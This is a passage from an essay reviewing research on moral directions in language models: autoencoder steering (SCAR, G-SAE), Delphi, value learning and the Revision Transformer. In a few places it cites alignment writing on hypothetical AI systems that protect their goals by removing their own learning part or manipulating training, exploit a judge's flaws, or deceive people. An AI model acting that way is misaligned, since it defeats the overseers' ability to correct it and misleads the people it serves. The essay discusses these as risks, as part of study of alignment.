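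Finding the right feature afterwards is error-prone. Liga and colleagues searched a small Llama model's autoencoder and found 91 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but these features mostly detected the word "morally", which ended every moral prompt. When the researchers replaced that word with "typically", the features' average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007. When they put "morally" at the end of the neutral prompts, the average there rose from 0.001 to 0.096.

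The lab's solution is to choose the feature in advance. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, add an autoencoder to a language model that otherwise stays unchanged, and train one of its features to indicate a chosen concept. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

total error = reconstruction error + labelling error

The reconstruction error measures how far the autoencoder's output is from the original hidden state, relative to the size of that state. The labelling error depends only on the reserved feature's value, f, which lies between 0 and 1. The error is −ln(f) for toxic text and −ln(1 − f) for harmless text. For a toxic passage, it is 0.11 when f is 0.9 and 2.30 when f is 0.1. Training reduces this error, so it pushes f towards 1 for toxic text and towards 0 for harmless text.

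To steer the model, the program turns the reserved feature up or down before the autoencoder converts the features back into a hidden state. This reduced toxicity by about 15% on average and by up to 30%, without lowering the model's scores on standard tests of its abilities. An autoencoder trained without the labels failed at the same task. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the GPT-2 filter, which are based on the number of prompts with at least one toxic completion.

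The labels for toxicity are Perspective's ratings of the texts in RealToxicityPrompts, so the feature is trained to match those ratings, including the mistaken ones. Each label applies to a whole passage, so even the word "the" counts as toxic during training when it appears in a toxic passage. The researchers rely on such errors averaging out over many texts.

### How cleanly a feature isolates a concept

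Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it represents one concept and nothing else. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, proposed a score for this and used it to test an improved version of SCAR, the guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE). The score combines three quantities:

- accuracy: how often the best single feature correctly shows whether the concept is present
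- isolation: 2 × (accuracy − accuracy of the best feature that remains after removing the first)
- sufficiency: 1 − the average gain in accuracy from using further features as well

score = accuracy × (isolation + sufficiency) / 2

For toxicity, the best feature of the guided autoencoder was right 78% of the time. Without it, the next-best feature was right 71% of the time, so the isolation is 2 × (0.78 − 0.71) = 0.14. Using more features raised the accuracy by 0.20 on average, so the sufficiency is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The score is therefore 0.78 × (0.14 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.37. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.26.

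Guidance helped more with other concepts than with toxicity. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for Shakespearean style, and from 0.28 to 0.62 on average for 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. The researchers suspect that toxicity is several concepts, including hate speech and profanity, and that separate features would suit it better. If so, even a carefully supervised "toxicity direction" mixes several concepts.

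A concept that left no trace in any feature would still score 0.25. Every accuracy would be 0.5, as with guessing, so the isolation would be 0, but the sufficiency would be 1 because further features wouldn't help either, which gives 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. The ordinary autoencoder scored almost the same, 0.26, although its best feature detected toxicity with 69% accuracy. The claim that guidance roughly doubles monosemanticity therefore means little, and the three components are more informative than the total. The score also works only for labelled concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) offers an alternative that needs no labels.

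### Toxicity and text quality

The guided autoencoder doesn't run while the model is being steered. Its decoder contains one direction for each feature, which shows how that feature contributes to the hidden state, and the program adds this direction directly:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × (length of hidden state / length of direction) × direction

If the hidden state has length 10, the direction has length 2 and the strength is −0.4, the program subtracts twice the direction, which moves the hidden state by a distance of 4. This operation differs from ordinary steering only in where the direction comes from.

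The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B. They calculated the success rate by averaging two ratings, one for whether the text included or left out the concept as intended and one for its grammar and coherence.

| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Difference between averages | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
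| Autoencoder without labels | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Guided autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Neither rating can exceed 1, so an average of 0.98 means that both were at least 0.96. Steering against toxicity evidently left the text readable. The lab hadn't measured readability for the GPT-2 filter. For private information, the average was 0.53, so either rating could have been very low.

For toxicity, the guided autoencoder was hardly better than a simple difference between averages, which uses the same labels and needs no autoencoder. Härle and colleagues note that a language model acting as judge preferred their method's texts in direct comparisons. They attribute the improvement on toxicity to adjusting the steering strength to how toxic the text already is, but they also say the method makes this adjustment only when it steers several concepts at once. The larger gains for style and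 private information better justify the extra training.

*AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods on 500 concepts, also found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Guided autoencoders may avoid some weaknesses of ordinary ones because they use labels, but the result is still a good reason to try the simple difference first. A developer can also read the autoencoder's reserved feature to detect a concept without steering, which may justify the effort of training one.

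These methods differ from the moral direction in BERT in almost every respect.

| | BERT direction with GPT-2 filter | SCAR and G-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Largest variation among selected verbs | Texts labelled for a concept |
| Location | Separate model outside the generator | Inside the generator |
| Use | Scores possible next tokens and removes some | Changes the hidden state |

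SCAR and its successor provide better evidence about cause and effect than the earlier work did, because they intervene inside the model. A filter changes GPT-2's output whether or not GPT-2 itself distinguishes good from bad, so the filter's success revealed nothing about GPT-2. When a modest push inside a model makes its text less toxic but keeps it fluent, the model's own calculations must depend on something close to the direction of that push. As with safety guidance, though, the judgement of what is unwanted comes from outside the model, here from the labels.

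### One moral direction or several

Studies from 2026 find several moral directions in language models when they compare topics, and a single direction when they compare verdicts. They mostly tested open models from 2024 and 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate classifier for each of six moral foundations to distinguish sentences about that foundation from neutral ones. The resulting directions overlapped far more than those for a matched set of non-moral concepts (an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013), so the method itself doesn't explain the overlap. Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out that the overlap reflects emotional intensity rather than morality.

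*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports one dominant moral direction in a single collection of stories, and a three-dimensional moral space when directions from three datasets are combined. The number of dimensions is less informative than it seems, because any three directions span three dimensions unless one is a linear combination of the others. The low cosine of 0.36 between the direction from the ETHICS dataset and the direction from all the data together is more informative, since it shows that a researcher with one dataset could easily mistake its direction for the model's moral direction.

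The choice of comparison can also remove what the directions share. *Tracing Moral Foundations* computes some of its directions by subtracting the average for all the other foundations from the average for one. This cancels out any general moral component, so these directions can't rule one out. The paper also compares moral violations with breaches of social convention, which avoids this problem. On real Reddit posts, the scores for the two kinds of text differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations in models without instruction training, so the directions are real but far from cleanly separated.

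All these directions indicate what kind of moral matter a text is about. The direction in BERT was supposed to indicate whether an action is good or bad. The evidence suggests that models have a single direction for this, but that it isn't specifically moral. Liga and colleagues found such a direction in each of the 14 models they studied. Adding it to the hidden state at the end of a prompt shifted verdicts on theft, rudeness, risky shortcuts and even whether a harvest was good.

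They also switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that most influenced each model's moral verdicts. This removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, whereas switching off ten random heads removed 1–3%. Information about whether a matter is moral had a much smaller influence. When the researchers removed or exchanged the direction that marks this, the preference for the better action in moral cases fell by 2–11% in seven of the eight models they tested.

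## What the work contributes to alignment and value learning

In their paper on BERT, Schramowski and colleagues wrote that giving AI systems human values "may not be insurmountable in the long run", but in the same paragraph they denied that their study aims to teach machines right and wrong. The two statements are compatible if finding norms in a model is only an early step. The group also suggested that a system with a better representation of language may acquire more accurate information about right and wrong. If so, general progress in language modelling would solve part of the alignment problem. The size of that part depends on what else a system needs before it acts on human values, which is the subject of research on value learning.

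### From evidence to action

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the example of a machine whose task is to cure cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and nobody can list all the missing conditions by hand. Soares considers having the machine learn from labelled examples which outcomes people value, much as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. The machine would then have to choose its actions based on what it had learned, and ask its operators where the examples were ambiguous.

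Stuart Russell proposes three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer to people. It would gain nothing by asking them if it were certain of its objective. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value an action at +10 and a 40% chance of −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, provided the owner knows what they want.

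Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this idea as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows how to calculate it. Older methods inferred people's goals from behavior that pursued those goals as efficiently as possible. In the game, the human can earn more reward by teaching the robot than by behaving that way.

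In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human's best choice in isolation is two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude only that it lies between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign of a nearly even preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

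The moral direction covers only some of these steps.

| Step | Value learning | Moral direction in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Choices, answers or labels from the people concerned | Books, Wikipedia, labelled sentence pairs and a list of verbs |
| Inference | What these people want | How strongly texts link an action with approval |
| Uncertainty | A range of possible preferences, which new evidence narrows | One fixed number |
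| Action | The system chooses what to do | A separate program removes words from GPT-2's options |

The most important thing a moral score lacks is a measure of uncertainty. Russell notes that a system that can't expect further evidence may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the result as if it were certain. A moral score works like such an average. BERT gives helping old people a score of 0.1, which doesn't show whether the texts express only mild approval or the model has little information. A program that relies on the score therefore can't use it to decide when to ask for guidance.

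Text does have an advantage over behaviour because it can express values that people rarely have occasion to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some values from others, assuming that they have a rational structure. Written opinions could also provide some of the missing evidence. For example, many people have written about eating humans, but few have been in a situation where their behaviour would show what they think of it.

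The robot in the game also needs an initial belief about human preferences. Moral scores could supply one, which the robot would then correct using evidence from the actual user. I wouldn't be confident that this works, since nobody has tested BERT's moral direction in that role. However, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), other researchers used a related system, Delphi, as a "value prior" for agents that learn by trial and error in text-based games. Delphi was trained on people's moral judgements.

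### Common opinion and the dispute over Delphi

People's shared opinions can be wrong, and a system that learns them will learn the errors too. This objection was central to the dispute over Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in an action and Delphi returned a verdict, such as "okay" for killing a bear to save a child and "wrong" for killing one to please a child.

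Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of the work, they report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

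Delphi's public reception was less favorable. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and that a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Delphi also gave a favorable verdict on spending 15 million dollars on one's children's Christmas presents, but labeled spending 15 billion wasteful.

Talat and colleagues wrote that a model that makes moral judgements is unsafe however accurate it is. Jiang's team called Delphi descriptive, but in the critics' view any system that issues moral judgements sets norms. They also rejected averaging people's moral opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average comes close because the ox has a true weight. Moral opinions have no such true value, and an average can reflect prejudice, such as that held by majorities in parts of Europe against Roma. Societies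 correct their norms through dissent and debate, but when a model gives a verdict, there is nobody to argue with or hold responsible. The critics would prefer safety features that, like seat belts, protect people without any knowledge of ethics.

Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that general principles must also correct those judgements. The researchers say that Delphi implements only the first half of this procedure and isn't ready to serve as an authority on daily decisions. They also reject a sharp line between morals and social conventions, in response to the complaint that Delphi's data mix ethics with manners and health advice.

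Their tests confirm part of the criticism. They had Delphi judge statements that 213 groups of people have various human rights. It disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor people. When the statements said people *should* have these rights, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may reflect how the world is rather than what Delphi's annotators wanted. Extra training on judgements about users' queries, many of them about social groups, roughly halved both overall rates.

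The team also combined Delphi with rules such as "do not kill". The combined system breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts from Delphi and the rules, and looks for the conclusion that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone rated mass genocide for the greater good as neutral, and the combined system rated it as negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately difficult queries and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

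Adding rules to correct a system that learns from examples is a reasonable answer to the charge that it blindly follows the majority. But Jiang and colleagues prefer learning from examples partly because it limits the influence of the researchers' own values, and having someone choose the rules brings that influence back. The combined system's reasons are easier to inspect, though this doesn't settle who is responsible for a bad verdict.

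High agreement with people isn't enough to show that a model is ethically competent either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and warn that most tests check only whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. This warning applies to both Delphi's 92.8% and BERT's correlation of 0.79 with the online participants.

Talat and colleagues cite the Darmstadt work as research into what language models already represent, and reserve their main criticism for models trained to give verdicts. The moral direction sets norms when it is used as a filter for GPT-2, but not when it is used only as a measurement. The objection to averaging applies to both uses, since BERT's scores blend the views of everyone who wrote its training texts. Accountability is arguably worse than with Delphi, whose annotators at least knew they were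 giving judgements.

Even a perfect record of what people value might be the wrong target. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have some of our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, which is a poor reason to think them correct. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this makes it difficult even to state the alignment problem. The best reply is to set a more modest goal, a system that avoids what nearly everyone condemns. Such a system would be useful, and developers needn't wait for philosophers to agree before building it. They could write down the plainest of these norms, so a learned score would be useful only in cases they didn't foresee.

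### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A system clever enough to work out what people intended won't necessarily act on it. Soares compares this with how people respond to evolution. We understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but we use contraceptives anyway.

The GPT-2 experiment shows the difference on a small scale. The moral scores came from SBERT, and GPT-2 kept favouring abusive words until a separate program removed them. The lab can reply that this is good enough, because a filter works whatever the generator would otherwise have written, and later methods that steer a model's internal state also change its output directly. I find that reply convincing for programs that only produce text or images.

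The contribution is weaker for systems that pursue goals of their own. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values when it starts learning. Those values can make it unwilling to learn new ones, or give it a reason to manipulate the learning process. Soares describes a system that predicts more training data would change its goals, so it removes the part of itself that learns.

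A frozen copy of SBERT has no goals to protect, which is a reason to keep the judge separate from the agent. But a frozen judge also can't learn from its mistakes, and an agent might find and exploit them.

### Searching for high scores

Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then having it produce as much happiness as possible. Soares objects that the system would do best by building huge numbers of easily made puppets that look happy. The recogniser may be accurate in ordinary life, where nearly everything that smiles like a person is a person, but the highest scores come from situations outside ordinary life.

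The Moral Choice Machine had the same weakness, and it was very easy to find. Complimenting the victims was enough to raise its score for harming people.

A score that works well as a filter can still be dangerous as a goal. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than any harmless text. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 50 random texts would choose such a text about once in 200 attempts. A program using the same score to search a million texts would find around 100 of them and choose one almost every time.

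The Darmstadt filter is a relatively safe use of moral scores, because GPT-2 proposes words that are probable anyway and the filter mostly just removes those that score below a threshold. Soares doubts that such constraints can hold back a powerful system, because it would still have the same goal and would pursue it by the closest means the constraints allow. This objection has little force against the lab's experiment, since GPT-2 did not have the goal of insulting people. It would have much more force against an agent that received moral scores as rewards.

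The danger extends beyond scores from text to systems that learn from people's behaviour. *New year, new research agenda post*, an essay on value learning, describes an AI system that assumes people can't be manipulated. If it deceives them and they rate the result highly, it infers that they love being deceived. A system that learns from behaviour therefore needs a realistic model of human error, which a moral direction doesn't provide.

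Delphi provides some evidence that gently guiding a language model with a moral score is useful. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose among candidate sentences while GPT-2 wrote 100 short stories. Human raters found these stories more considerate and caring than those from the other methods, including one that used a sentiment classifier, and the language was no worse. The Darmstadt group had not compared its method with a sentiment classifier or measured the quality of the language. The result suggests that a moral score can improve text beyond making it more pleasant, at least if the score is trained on people's judgements.

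### Disagreement and the Revision Transformer

A single score can't show whether people disagree, since an average of 0 can mean either indifference or an even split. Value learning hasn't settled how to handle disagreement either. The basic version of Russell's game has only one human, and Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests as an open problem. Soares asks whether children, animals and future people count.

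Computing a direction for each language didn't recover the differences between national surveys. The lab had meanwhile tried another approach, which keeps corrections outside the language model so that each person or group can have their own. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Revision Transformers*, describe a program that works as follows:

1. It computes a sentence embedding for the user's question and compares it with a collection of stored examples.
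2. If the closest example has a cosine similarity above 0.875, the program puts it in front of the question.
3. The language model answers the combined text.
4. If no example is close enough, the program tells the user that it is uncertain and asks for one.

The user can also add, change or delete examples after a bad answer. In one demonstration, the model answered that aircraft were good for the environment. It changed its answer when given a stored statement that aircraft pollute, which had a similarity of 0.90 to the question. The same statement had no effect on its answer to a question about the fastest way to New York. The similarity there was only 0.69, so the usual threshold would have excluded the statement anyway.

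The researchers tested the method on part of Delphi's dataset, using a language model called T0 that they left unchanged.

| Stored examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 398,468 (all training examples) | 86% |
| 29,825 (a selection) | 86% |
| 32,912 (after a second round of feedback) | 91% |

The method also raised the accuracy of Bloom, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters, from 71% to 90%. A fairly small collection of examples can evidently change a model's answers without retraining, and anyone can read the example that led to a given answer.

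No users took part, however. The program picked the smaller collection by checking which training examples led to correct answers on a separate set of questions. About 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions had no close match, and the second round, which was meant to help with these, supplied one for roughly 3,000. If T0 had previously been right on 63% of those 3,000, correcting all the others would raise overall accuracy by less than three points, so some of the five-point gain probably came from better matches for other questions.

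The dataset makes the task easier still, because it includes many judgements several times in different words. A stored example may be almost the same as a test question, with the answer attached. A useful control would return that stored answer directly, without a language model. The test also treats the dataset as one user, so it can't show whether two people with opposing values would each get a model that suits them, which is the method's main selling point.

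The Revision Transformer still comes closer to value learning than anything else the lab has built. It is meant to get its evidence from its user, it changes its answers when it receives new evidence, and it sometimes asks the user questions. But its uncertainty reflects only whether it has stored a similar sentence. It may therefore ask about a trivial matter because the wording is new, and a misleading match may lead it to answer a serious question confidently. Soares foresaw a version of this problem, in which a system spends weeks asking its operators about wind and altitude before it asks whether people need brains.

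Personal control also lets a user store the opposite of a sound moral rule, which the program would then pass to the model as relevant context. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest building some values into the model itself, so that users couldn't overwrite them and only an organised update could change them. This raises the question of who decides on those values.

### Who sets the norms

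Each of these systems gives the decision to different people.

| System | Source of the norms | How to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Moral direction | Authors of the training texts and the researchers who chose the verbs | Choose other verbs or another model |
| Delphi | Mostly educated white crowdworkers in the US | Train it again |
| Revision Transformer | The language model and the user | Edit the stored examples |
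| LlavaGuard | The lab's annotators and whoever writes the policy | Edit the policy |
| Assistant trained on written principles | The company that develops it | Train it again |

Some makers of chat assistants use the method in the last row. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Like LlavaGuard's policies, its principles are rules written in ordinary language. An operator can change a guard model's policy in a minute without changing the image generator. Training on principles, however, is meant to change the assistant's own behaviour, including in situations that no rule mentions. Users can't undo this training by editing a text, and it is harder to trace an answer to a particular principle.

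Written rules don't settle everything for either LlavaGuard or an assistant trained on a set of principles. LlavaGuard's annotators influenced what counts as "respectful news coverage", and the assistant's training depends on a person or another model judging whether an answer fits the principles. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them, but doesn't let outsiders help decide what they are.

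Friedrich and colleagues hope that editable examples will make AI more democratic by returning power to users. This is sensible for choices that mainly affect the user, such as whether a recipe may contain meat, but it isn't very democratic when the choices affect other people, because each user decides alone. Soares worries about the opposite extreme, a very powerful system controlled by a tiny group. An image filter poses far less risk than that, though the people whose pictures it blocks rarely have a say in its policy.

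### Uptake by other researchers

The lab's argument about values has had little visible influence on the literature on value learning. Russell's essay cites publications up to 2020 but none from Darmstadt, though this is weak evidence because the essay is short and about learning from behaviour. Talat and colleagues mention the lab's papers in one sentence of their survey of related work. Other groups have made far more use of the lab's tools, which they can do whether or not BERT has a moral direction. They test image generators with Q16 and the I2P prompts, and Piao and colleagues trained a competing guard model on LlavaGuard's data.
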